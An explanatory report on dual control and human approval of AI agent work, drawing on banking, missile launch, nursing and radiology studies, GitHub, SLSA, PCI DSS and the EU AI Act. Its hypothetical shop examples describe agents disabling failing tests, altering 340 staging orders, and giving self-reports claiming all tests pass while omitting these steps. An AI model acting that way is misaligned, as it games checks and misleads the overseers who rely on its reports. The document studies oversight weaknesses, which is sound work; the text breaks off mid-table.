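# Human review of AI agent actions when the reviewer lacks the agent's context or an independent view

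## What does dual control assume about the second person?

Dual control requires two parties for an action, one to prepare it and another to approve it. Banks apply it to large payments, air forces to nuclear weapons, and software companies to code changes. Companies that give work to AI systems often keep the rule, with the AI preparing a change and a person approving it. How much protection this gives depends on what that person can see, understand and refuse.

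An AI agent works on a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or editing files. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes text requesting an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. This continues until the model writes a closing message or the software stops the loop, which may happen after ten rounds or several hundred.

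Suppose a shop asks an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice for delivery. The agent searches the shop's code, opens eleven files, places a trial order, tries a fix that doesn't work, undoes it, switches off a test that keeps failing, tries a second fix and stops. The agent's trajectory is this full sequence of actions, along with the result of every command and the text the model produced along the way. The software that runs the agent records the actions in a log, and the agent doesn't write any of it.

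The person who approves the repair may see a much shorter record, such as a diff or the agent's self-report. A diff shows the lines added, removed or changed between two versions of a set of files. The shop's diff would show the second repair and the line that switches off the test, but not the failed first repair or anything the agent read. The self-report is the agent's own account of its work, perhaps two sentences saying that the duplicate charge is gone and all tests pass. The tests pass because the failing one no longer runs. On software projects, the diff and the self-report usually arrive together in a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it joins the project.

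If an agent answers customers or prepares payments, its approver may see a draft letter or a completed form instead of a diff. The agent still leaves a trajectory, and usually a log and a self-report.

### Names for the rule

The military version of dual control is the two-person rule. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *two-person control* as continuous surveillance and control of material by at least two authorised people, each "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized procedures" and each familiar with the security requirements. In banks, where dual control is called "maker and checker" or "four eyes", one employee creates a transaction and another confirms it before it goes ahead.

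Separation of duties is the wider idea that no one person should control a whole process. The US government's catalogue of security controls, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces in *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, gives the example that security staff who manage access rights should not also manage the audits. An organisation can separate duties without having dual control over any particular action. NCUA's *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, guidance from the US regulator of credit unions, names an initiator, an approver and a reconciler. The approver acts before the money leaves, but the reconciler compares the books afterwards, too late to stop the transfer.

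Organisations want a second person to stop a dishonest maker, or a thief who has taken over the maker's account, and to catch honest mistakes. The same government catalogue, in the entry that myctrl.tools reproduces as *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, presents dual authorisation as a defence against insider threats and advises organisations to rotate the duty so that pairs do not collude. *AFI 91-101* (2020), the U.S. Air Force's instruction on nuclear weapons safety, covers both aims. It says the two-person concept should keep a lone individual from performing either an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure on a weapon. Having a different person check the work helps a good deal against a thief, but catching a mistake requires a checker who would notice it.

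### A missile launch and a bank payment

Two officers staffed Delta One, a launch centre for Minuteman missiles. An order to fire would have reached them as a coded message over a loudspeaker. According to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missle*, both would have opened a locked box of authentication codes, known as "cookies", and agreed that the order was genuine. In the rest of the procedure, described in the National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday*, each officer took one of two keys from a safe. The commander called out the code, the deputy verified and repeated each character, and both turned their keys in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The launch still needed a second vote from another launch centre or an airborne command post. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force, in *Launching Missiles*, puts the sequence at less than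 five minutes.

*Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank*, a 2014 ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit on a bank's security for wire transfers, describes how dual control works in banking. A clerk at the customer's office enters a payment order in the bank's online system, which holds it in a separate queue until a second authorised user logs in with a different user ID and password and approves it.

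The two controls have the same form, but the second person does different work in each. The deputy at Delta One compares codes. He doesn't need to know why the president gave the order or whether it is wise, and the procedure includes no step for asking. (The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering after he asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.) The second clerk has to decide whether the payment should be made, and has no sealed code to check it against.

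Citigroup's mistaken payment to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon illustrates what a second person may need to know to catch an error. In August 2020 the bank meant to send $7.8 million in interest but instead paid off the whole $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, as Claims Journal reported in *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). The loan and the lenders were real, so a checker who compared only names and account numbers could have found everything in order. To see the mistake, the checker had to know that only interest was due and understand from the screen what the order would do.

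### What the checker must have

Separate identity is the easiest condition to enforce. The missile crew enforces it with twelve feet of distance, and the bank with a second password. LexBlog's *court rejects transactional analysis as requirement for commercially reasonable security procedure* (2014) quotes the appeals court's reasoning that a thief who had one employee's password and internet address would still need a second, wholly independent set of credentials. That requirement makes theft harder, but it doesn't protect against a clerk typing an extra zero unless the second clerk reads the amount.

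The checker needs context comparable to the maker's, meaning access to the facts, instructions and intermediate results that the maker used. Without it, a checker can read the amount of a payment but not know what it should be. The U.S. Air Force provides this context by keeping the second person beside the work. Its rules allow a team member to be out of sight briefly when constant observation is unsafe or physically impossible. Staff who control entry to a restricted area can't count as the second person for those inside. They may be trustworthy and nearby but still unable to see the weapon. A payment checker usually has a similarly limited view, seeing a few fields on a screen but not the phone call, invoice or loan agreement behind the order unless somebody passes it along.

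Dual control also assumes that the second person is competent, because someone can watch every step and not recognise a wrong one. Air Force team members must know the safety requirements of the task they perform and be able to detect an incorrect act promptly. For a launch officer, much of this is reading characters correctly and following a drill that crews rehearse every month. A payment checker needs to know the customer's business. Institutions can't always find someone with the knowledge required. NCUA accepts that a credit union with few staff may rely on a board member to approve wire requests. That board member may never have handled a wire transfer.

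The fourth condition is an independent view, meaning a judgement that rests on evidence the maker did not select or write. The launch officers each have one because both hear the same broadcast and have access to the codes, so the deputy need not rely on the commander's word. A second clerk who reads only what the first clerk entered has nothing to check it against. Banks address this with callbacks, in which an employee phones the customer to confirm the request, adding evidence from outside the first clerk's paperwork. Examiners at the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, consider callbacks and customer confirmations when they review funds transfers.

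Even with outside evidence, a checker who has already seen the maker's answer is doing a primed check and may settle for agreeing. Experiments can measure how often people do this.

The time a second person needs depends on the kind of check. The missile procedure fits into five minutes because comparing a code takes seconds, but nobody could read a loan agreement in that time. Under the government catalogue reproduced by myctrl.tools, organisations should consider the risk of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety needs an immediate response.

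Finally, the checker must be able to refuse. The Air Force makes this a duty: a team member who sees an incorrect procedure must take immediate steps to stop it. In the bank's system, a checker can refuse by doing nothing, since an order that nobody approves stays in the queue. Launch officers have limited power to refuse. One crew cannot launch alone, but several other launch centres together can override a centre that tries to block an authorised launch, as Wiese explains in *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article on the Minuteman III. The screening programme for missile crews also removes people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The Air Force wants officers to refuse false orders and obey genuine ones, and it can ask this of them because they can use the code to tell the two apart.

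A checker is a peer of the maker if they have comparable evidence and competence and form a separate judgement. The deputy is a peer for the narrow task of authenticating a message. The second clerk is a peer only if the bank makes an effort to meet these conditions.

### What a second check is worth

Some simple arithmetic helps to show how much depends on the separate judgement. Let the maker err at rate e. In a share c of cases the checker simply adopts the maker's view, and every error in that share gets through. In the remaining share, 1 − c, the checker judges independently and misses a share m of the errors. The rate of uncaught errors is then

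e × [c + (1 − c)m]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maker takes 10,000 actions and gets 100 wrong (e = 1%), and that a checker who judges independently misses 20% of those errors (m = 20%). If the checker always judges independently (c = 0), 20 errors get through, or 1 in 500 actions. If the checker goes along with the maker half the time (c = 50%), 50 errors pass unchecked and the checker misses 10 of the other 50, for a total of 60, or about 1 in 167 actions. At c = 100%, all 100 errors get through, or 1 in 100 actions, the same rate as with no checker.

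A more skilful checker can't make up for this. If c stays at 50% and m is zero, meaning the checker never misses an error when actually judging, 50 errors still get through, or 1 in 200. The mediocre checker who always judges lets through far fewer.

The value of m, the share of the maker's errors that the checker misses, is also easy to get wrong. It can be much higher than the checker's ordinary error rate, because whatever misled the maker may well mislead the checker too. The appeals court's case for dual control assumes that these shared errors, which the check does not catch, are rare. In the passage from LexBlog, the judges say that one in every few thousand recipients of a malicious email clicks on the link, and that two employees of the same company are quite unlikely to fall for the same scam. At one in 3,000, two independent recipients would both click about once in nine million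 cases. But two colleagues who sat through the same training and received the same convincing email are not independent, so the true rate could be orders of magnitude higher.

The formula also treats c as the same for easy and hard errors, but people might well go along with the maker mostly where the matter is hard to judge. Suppose that 50 of the 100 errors are hard, and that the checker adopts the maker's view on 90% of these and misses 40% of the rest. For the 50 easy errors, the figures are 10% and zero. The averages are still 50% and 20%, but 52 errors now get through instead of 60, and 47 of the 52 are hard. If hard errors also do more harm, using a single rate can make the check look safer than it is. Nor is the formula useful for assessing sabotage, because a maker that intends harm can pick the cases where the checker tends to go along.

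### When the maker is an agent

When the maker is an agent, five of the six conditions come into doubt. The approver and the agent are distinct, but the approver may also have given the agent its instructions, so it is arguable whether two parties acted or one party with a tool. Comparable context is doubtful because the approver may see only a diff and a paragraph about a trajectory of several hundred steps. The approver's view may not be independent, because the agent wrote that paragraph and perhaps also the tests that seem to confirm it. Time is a problem if agents produce changes faster than anyone can read them. It is also an open question whether any human is competent to follow the work well enough to count as a peer.

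In the formula, a lack of context, competence or time would raise m, and reliance on the agent's own account would raise c. Haste could also raise c. Most of the direct evidence on the size of these effects comes from software development. The same reasoning applies to someone who approves an agent's payments or its letters to customers, but the error rates may differ.

It is safer to assume that the second person can refuse, since software can hold an agent's action in a queue just as the bank's system holds a payment. But the approver still needs a reason to refuse, and has to get it from the evidence on the screen.

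## What happens when a human checker is shown the maker's answer first?

Double data entry keeps c, the share of cases in which the checker simply adopts the maker's view, close to zero. One operator types a paper record, such as a patient's questionnaire from a drug trial, into a database. A second operator types the same record without seeing the first version. Software then compares the two versions field by field, and wherever they differ, someone checks the paper to see which is right.

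Suppose, with invented numbers, that each operator mistypes one field in 200. If their slips are unrelated, both get the same field wrong about once in 40,000 fields, and the software misses the error only if both typed the same wrong thing. This works even if the second operator trusts the first, because the second operator only has to type. Most of the remaining errors come from the paper itself, such as a handwritten 7 that both operators read as a 1.

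If the second operator instead reads the first one's entry on the screen, glances at the paper and clicks "correct", the check is faster and two people have still handled every record. But the second operator can agree without reading the paper properly, and the software can't detect this. Many workplace checks still show the reviewer the first answer, because double entry suits only tasks where two correct answers are identical, and two good letters to the same customer, for example, may not share a sentence.

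Some hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, a rule close to the first arrangement. Researchers have observed how nurses carry out these checks.

### Medication rounds at a Sydney hospital

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) studied nine wards of a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney over 22 weeks in 2016. Trained observers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer then compared each observed dose with the child's chart, without knowing whether anyone had double-checked it.

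Hospital policy said that in an independent check, the second nurse had to verify the order, the right dose for the child's weight, the calculation and the amount in the syringe, and neither nurse could tell the other the details before or during the check. The observers counted a check as independent only if the nurses did every visible step separately. If one nurse gave the other a detail at any step, such as the name of the drug, they counted the check as primed.

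The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses completed one for more than 93% of these, but only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check, while 3,296 got a primed one. Comparisons between the review of agent work and earlier human checks should therefore take into account that most of those human checks were primed. Records of such checks can also mislead, because a documented check may be anything from separate verification to a joint confirmation, according to *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a more recent review of research on the practice.

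The primed checks made no measurable difference. Observers found 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. These figures are high because they include any departure from the order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and one dose can have several. About 41% of the doses had at least one error. After adjusting for 13 features of the patients, nurses and setting, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the odds of an error with a double check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). The data are therefore consistent with anything from a cut of about a third in the odds to a rise of about a fifth.

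That comparison rests on only 231 doses with an incomplete check or none, and nurses decided which doses those were, so they were not a random sample. The study would understate the benefit of checking if nurses skipped checks on simple doses, and overstate it if they skipped checks when rushed. The adjustment can correct only for what the observers recorded. The researchers also had to pool the 36 independent checks with the primed ones, so their result does not show whether the policy would work if nurses followed it.

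The result was different where the policy let nurses choose whether to ask for a second check. They asked for one on 416 of 1,577 doses, and the error rate was 29 per 100 with the check and 37 without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of these checks were independent, so primed checks may well catch errors when a nurse chooses to ask for one. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked more often than most of their colleagues, and Westbrook and colleagues suggest they did so when unsure. The error rate may also have been lower because nurses who had time to find a colleague had time to prepare the dose carefully.

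Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, the required checks used about 133 nurse-hours a day.

### One nurse against two

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox, Li and colleagues, 2019) found only 13 studies published up to October 2018 and rated three as good. Of the two good studies that compared error rates, an observational study of 1,058 doses at a Finnish hospital linked double-checking to less than half the odds of an error, and a small simulation trial found no significant association. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients, and only three of them reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so it is hard to know whether double-checking failed or nurses seldom did it properly.

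In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, which promotes these checks, agreed that good studies are scarce but objected to the review's conclusion. The institute is right that missing evidence of a benefit doesn't prove there is none. But it has also claimed that there is already enough evidence that independent checks are worth the effort when used judiciously, and Westbrook and colleagues dispute this.

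In the simulation trial, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder, Watson and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to give a simulated patient either midazolam or insulin. A single nurse could check midazolam, a sedative, but hospital policy required two to check insulin. The experimenters planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug in each scenario. Two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group (9%) caught the wrong dose, compared with seven of the 21 in the double-check group (33%). The wrong drug was caught by 54% of the single-check group and 100% of the double-check group.

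Two nurses seem to have done better than one, although the trial was too small to show by how much. For the wrong dose, the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.90 to almost 28. The drugs also differed, and nurses may be warier of insulin whatever the policy. Koyama and colleagues note that, within the double-check group, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed checks did. But random assignment decided only which pairs had to double-check, so the pairs who checked independently may have been more careful anyway. Even in the double-check group, 14 of 21 pairs missed the wrong dose.

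### Second readings of mammograms and biopsies

Radiology and pathology allow a cleaner test, because a second reader can examine the same image or slide with or without seeing the first reader's opinion.

In the southern Netherlands, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading*, compared two ways of doing this on 87,487 mammograms taken between July 2009 and July 2011. The programme alternated monthly between letting the second radiologist know the first one's decision and having the second read blind, so radiologists could not choose the blind method for difficult cases.

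With blind reading, the programme found 83% of the cancers, compared with 76% when the second reader knew the first reader's decision. For every 1,000 women screened, blind reading found 0.9 more cancers and called back 4.4 more women for further tests, or roughly five extra callbacks for each extra cancer. Both increases would make sense if radiologists are less likely to call a woman back when they know a colleague saw nothing. No third reader settled disagreements, which may have made the difference larger. Sending disputed cases to a third reader could avoid some of the false alarms but might miss some of the cancers.

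Elmore and colleagues (2022) measured the influence of a prior diagnosis more directly in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*. Dermatopathologists, who diagnose skin disease from tissue samples, each read a set of 18 biopsies of lesions that could be melanoma. They later read the same set again, and this time the researchers showed them another doctor's diagnosis for a randomly selected subset of the cases. The diagnosis shown was always more or less severe than the participant's own first diagnosis, according to the University of Washington's account of the trial.

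The second readings moved towards the opinion shown. Healio (2022) reports that participants were 1.38 times as likely to give a lower diagnosis when the prior opinion was lower, and 1.52 times as likely to give a higher one when it was higher. Some changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. Before the trial, 85% said they preferred to see the first opinion, and none said it greatly influenced them. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports a similar effect among those who said they were "not at all influenced". A checker's claim to have judged independently is therefore weak evidence that they did.

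The trial doesn't show that second readers generally do better without the first opinion, because participants saw only opinions that contradicted their own. In ordinary practice the first doctor is often right, and knowing the first diagnosis may help a careless second reader avoid a mistake. Elmore and colleagues recommend blinding when the aim is an independent diagnosis.

### Why the second person agrees

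A double check can miss an error because nobody looks at the faulty step, or because somebody looks and sees nothing wrong. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 of them, the nurses checked the faulty step and didn't notice the error.

Confirmation bias is one explanation. A nurse who has just heard "five milligrams" expects to see five milligrams on the syringe and reads an ambiguous marking as a five. A related effect is anchoring, in which the first value a person sees or hears pulls their later estimate toward it. Koyama and colleagues cite theory that any priming between two checks can substantially lower the chance of catching an error. They also doubt that checks on a real ward are ever fully independent, because the second nurse knows whose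 work it is and may trust an experienced colleague's preparation before looking at it.

That trust can turn into deference, where a junior nurse sees a problem but doesn't correct a senior one. The checker can also influence the first nurse. In the trial by Douglass and colleagues, some first nurses voiced a doubt, and the second nurse wrongly reassured them or hurried them along.

Repetition also makes checks less effective. Westbrook and colleagues mention a cancer centre in Singapore that dropped mandatory double-checking after an attempt to make it independent failed and amid concerns that it had become a "ritualistic chant". Nurses may keep doing the easy parts of the routine, such as comparing two labels, but skip the hard ones, such as redoing a calculation to check it. Alsulami, Choonara and Conroy (2014), in *Paediatric nurses' adherence to the double-checking process during medication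 administration*, observed nurses at a British children's hospital. Koyama and colleagues report that these nurses double-checked 11 of 15 steps at least 90% of the time but the dose calculation only 30% of the time.

Finally, each person may rely on the other to catch errors. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it can weaken a check even when the checker hasn't been shown the first person's answer. Researchers who argued against mandatory double-checking in an opinion piece, Hospital + Healthcare's *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, tested this in a simulation with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. The nurses in each pair sometimes checked drugs alone and sometimes independently checked the same drugs, with errors planted throughout.

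Nurses caught 66% of the errors when they checked alone and 78% when two checked independently. If two people each catch 66% and their misses are unrelated, together they should catch about 89%. Part of the shortfall may come from errors that are hard for everyone, and part from reduced effort. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first checker of a pair, when they knew a colleague would look next. An independent second check brought these nurses no significant gain (73% alone, 67% for pairs), while more experienced nurses improved from 63% to 83%.

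In the same opinion piece, the researchers cite an evaluation of ending mandatory double checks for high-risk drugs. It covered 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital. Deaths from drug errors are rare enough that a group of this size might not reveal a change.

Confirmation bias should carry over to the approval of agent work more readily than deference to a senior colleague. It can arise from any answer on the screen, whether a person or an agent put it there. Deference depends on hospital ranks, and reviewers may trust an agent more or less than they would trust a person. The nurses could also check a doubtful first answer against the chart and the vial in seconds, but an agent's approver may not have such evidence within reach.

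## Who counts as the second person when an agent makes the change?

Suppose the shop's developer, who told the agent to fix the double delivery charge, then approves the agent's pull request. Two parties have been involved, the agent and the developer, but only one person has used any judgement. The developer knows what the repair was for, which many reviewers don't. But a developer who misunderstood the bug will have given the agent the wrong instructions, and will then check the repair against the same misunderstanding. This arrangement also doesn't stop a dishonest developer from asking an agent for a back door and then approving it.

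A colleague would be independent of the developer but might know nothing about the task beyond what is in the pull request. If a second AI agent gives the approval, no human may have looked at the change. Whether any of these arrangements satisfies a dual control rule depends on whom the rule treats as the maker and whom it allows as the checker.

### Copilot's pull requests on GitHub

GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, offers an agent called Copilot that takes on a coding task and opens a pull request with the result. A project can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a change. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that a developer's approval of their own Copilot pull request "won't count toward the required number", and that another reviewer must approve it. GitHub's earlier wording was more explicit that the excluded person is the one who asked Copilot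 to create the pull request.

GitHub therefore treats giving an agent a task much like writing the code. The developer can still read the change, send it back or click "approve", but their approval doesn't count toward the required number, so someone else has to approve it too. The rule has no effect in a project that doesn't require approvals. GitHub's software can check who approved a change but not what they understood, so the rule doesn't ensure that the second person knows anything about the task.

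By default, a human must click a button to give a separate approval before automated jobs, such as tests, run on Copilot's changes. These jobs may have access to passwords and other secrets, and the same check applies to outside contributors to open-source projects. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that has let administrators turn this safeguard off since March 2026. The person approving the jobs has to judge only whether the code is safe to run, so approved code may still have bugs, such as charging customers twice.

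Copilot can also review pull requests, but until recently GitHub recorded its reviews only as comments, not as approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces that administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required number. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, so a project might let Copilot approve changes to its documentation but not to its payment code. If someone adds to the change after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses, as a human's would.

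The announcement doesn't address whether Copilot may approve a pull request that Copilot's own agent opened. If so, a project that requires one approval could merge an agent's change that no human has read. Copilot's approval would count towards the total, but approval from the developer who set the task, and who at least knows what the change was for, would not. GitHub's rule no longer guarantees a second human reviewer where administrators have turned the feature on.

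### Two people under SLSA

SLSA is a security framework that software producers use to show that nobody has tampered with their code. For the highest level of source code security, SLSA's *Source* (version 1.2) requires "two or more trusted persons" to agree to each change to a protected branch, a line of development that the organisation guards with technical controls. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes, so an AI reviewer can't be one of the two.

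The two people can be the uploader and a reviewer, or two different reviewers. When an agent uploads a change, the second option clearly works if the developer who gave the instructions and a colleague both review it, since both are trusted persons. It's less clear whether the colleague's review alone is enough. Two people have agreed if the developer counts as the uploader because the agent acted on their behalf, but only one has if the agent is the uploader. GitHub would accept the colleague's approval in a project that requires one, so a team could satisfy GitHub's rule and still be unsure whether it meets SLSA's.

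SLSA's stated purpose is to prevent unilateral changes. This favours counting the developer and the agent as one party, because a developer who can direct an agent and give the only human approval can make a change alone. But instructing an agent is weak evidence that the developer agreed to the resulting code, so the safest reading is that the developer and a second person must both review the final version.

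SLSA makes an exception for a "trusted robot", which an organisation may allow to merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates the outside software a project relies on, and bots that move code between projects. The organisation must authorise the robot to act in explicitly defined contexts, and no single person may have influence over its identity or codebase. A coding agent could technically meet that last condition if its own software is locked down, but a single developer can still steer it with a prompt, and so can text in the files it reads. Extending the exception to general coding agents would therefore allow the unilateral changes that the two-person rule exists to prevent.

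SLSA also requires the system to show reviewers clearly what will happen if they accept the change, for example with a diff. It doesn't require the system to show how the maker arrived at the change.

### Payment-card code and the missing author

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS), version 4.0.1 (2024), requires companies that handle payment cards to review their custom software for vulnerabilities before release. If people do the review, they must be "individuals other than the originating code author" and must know about code-review techniques and secure coding. Management must also review and approve the change. The manager can be anyone formally accountable for releases who is neither the author nor the reviewer, so a human-written change reviewed this way needs at least three people.

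If an agent wrote the code, the number of people involved depends on who counts as the author. If the developer is the author, the number stays at three. If the agent is the author, the developer can be the reviewer, which leaves two people, the developer and a manager. The PCI Security Standards Council says the manager's approval serves partly to confirm that a review took place, so the developer may be the only person who reads the code closely.

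The clause doesn't specify which reading is right. In an interview on the PCI Security Standards Council's blog, the security company atsec described an internal policy that AI tools must not be used for authorship and that the human author is always responsible for what they produce. Under a policy like that, the developer is the author and someone else must do the review, but the standard doesn't impose atsec's policy on other companies.

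A company can also avoid the question by using automated reviews, which the standard permits. The conditions on a separate reviewer and management approval apply only "if manual code reviews are performed". An AI reviewer could therefore meet this requirement if it checks for the right vulnerabilities and the company fixes what it finds, though the standard's other rules on changes to live systems still apply.

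The PCI Security Standards Council comes closer than GitHub or SLSA to asking for comparable context. Its guidance describes code review as tiring and advises companies to give reviewers small amounts of code at a time, watch their workload and have them review applications they already know. But these are recommendations, and a company can meet the requirement with a qualified reviewer who has never seen the application.

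### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates AI systems according to what people use them for. Article 14, on human oversight, covers "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or identify people remotely by their faces. An agent that fixes a shop's delivery charges wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants generally would.

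The supplier of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 14(4), the overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for problems, stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

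These duties cover the checker's competence and power to refuse, but they don't amount to dual control. Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, and it doesn't prevent the person who instructs an agent from also overseeing it. An overseer can also understand a system's limitations without knowing what it did in a particular case. For example, a recruiter may know that an agent sometimes misreads foreign qualifications, but not whether it misread a particular applicant's.

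The fifth paragraph is much stricter. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera footage with a list of wanted people. The organisation using it may not act on an identification unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. The software is the maker here, and the two people are the checkers. According to recital 73 in the Act's preamble, one of them may be the person operating the system. GitHub, by contrast, doesn't count the developer who instructed the agent.

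Both checkers can look at the two faces, so they have more of the relevant evidence than someone who approves an agent's work from a summary. But their check is primed because they already know that the software matched the faces. When the right person isn't on a list of a million faces, the software may pick the closest lookalike, and two people could easily make the same mistake. The word "separately" suggests that each person should reach their own view, but Article 14 doesn't specify whether the second may see the first one's verdict. According to the preamble, automatically logging the two verifications could be enough, but the log wouldn't show how carefully either person looked.

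The two-person requirement doesn't apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because police and border agencies are among the most obvious users of this technology.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, which include recruitment and remote biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

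### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

A company can also try to improve the check by choosing a more senior reviewer. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, recounts a March 2026 Financial Times report that Amazon planned to do this. According to the report, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president responsible for Amazon's shopping site, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

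The reported rule followed four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes a six-hour incident that prevented shoppers from checking out or seeing their account information and product prices. An internal document for a meeting about the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of the document, reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

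Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It also says that only one of the incidents involved such a tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The evidence for the sign-off rule comes from press accounts of internal messages, and the company denies the rule, so it would be wrong to treat it as established policy.

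Other measures are less contested. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports, also from internal documents, that Amazon put temporary extra controls on changes to about 335 critical retail systems. After a separate interruption at AWS, its cloud business, Amazon itself said it had added "mandatory peer review for production access".

Senior sign-off might have prevented the incident with the outdated wiki, because a senior engineer is more competent and might have recognised the advice as wrong. But if the proposed action looked reasonable, the reviewer would have had to know that the wiki was out of date or trace the advice back to it. A rule limited to AI-written code wouldn't have applied, because the AI gave the advice and an engineer acted on it. A rule for all AI-assisted changes would have applied, provided that engineer disclosed the AI's help.

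### Who is accountable

Outside software development, the person who instructs an agent often also approves its actions. AWS's guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, describes both this arrangement and one with a separate reviewer. When the user is the reviewer, the agent pauses before an action and the user approves or rejects it. This can stop the agent from doing something the user never wanted, such as sending a letter to the wrong customer, but it doesn't check the user's own judgement. For riskier actions, such as financial transactions and deleting data, AWS recommends stricter approval, which may involve several reviewers.

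When the instructor approves the change alone, accountability is fairly simple because the same person requested and allowed it. When a colleague approves it instead, the instructor answers for the request and, under policies like atsec's, for the agent's work, while the colleague answers for letting the change through. PCI DSS also makes a manager accountable for the release. Under the AI Act, the legal duties fall mainly on the supplier and the organisation using the system, even though individual employees carry out the oversight. If Copilot gives the only counted approval, no individual reviewer is accountable, so responsibility falls most naturally on the organisation that enabled the feature and the developer who requested the change.

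Many open-source projects hold the human contributor responsible. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub, 118 of which had AI policies. Of those policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI. The practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed also wanted an identifiable owner to maintain the code after the project accepted it.

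Naming an owner helps when something goes wrong, but it doesn't help the approver understand what the agent did. Rahman and colleagues also cite research finding that people involved in reviewing AI-written pull requests often steer or supervise the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. A reviewer who tells the agent how to rewrite a change becomes partly its author, and under GitHub's reasoning another person should check the result.

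Approvers can also become accountable for actions they never see. Some systems let a reviewer approve a type of action once, and the agent can then repeat it without asking. AWS accepts this for routine work but advises companies to limit each grant to a specific command or resource and to make it revocable. If a reviewer grants blanket permission for refunds, for example, the records will list them as having authorised every later refund, including a fraudulent one made months afterwards.

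## What does a human reviewer of agent work see, and for how long?

In a hypothetical case, a developer at a shop asks an agent to repair a failing payment test. The test refunds one item from a discounted order and checks that the customer gets back what they paid, but the shop's code refunds the full price. The agent takes 59 actions: 34 search and read files, 12 run tests or other code, nine edit files, three read orders in a staging database, and one alters those orders. A staging database is a copy of the live one, where developers try out changes.

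The agent changes the refund calculation to subtract the discount, and the failing test passes. Then a second test, which refunds an order from before the shop offered discounts, fails because the new code crashes on the blank discount field. At action 38, the agent disables this second test. It then tries the new code on staging, where the code crashes on an old order for the same reason. At action 46, the agent runs a command that sets the discount to zero for 340 old orders, and the trial works. By the end, the agent has changed three files: the refund calculation, the order lookup code and the tests.

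The agent closes with four claims: the failing test now passes, refunds now account for discounts, all payment tests pass, and the new code works on the orders in staging. The first two are true. The third omits that one test no longer runs, and the fourth omits that the agent altered the orders first. If the shop deploys the change, refunds on old orders will crash because the live database still has the blanks.

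What the approver learns depends on which record they read:

| | Permission prompt at action 46 | Diff | Self-report | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One command | 46 lines in three files | Four sentences | 59 actions with their results, about 2,500 lines |
| Refund repair | Nothing | Every changed line | One sentence | Every edit, including those the agent undid |
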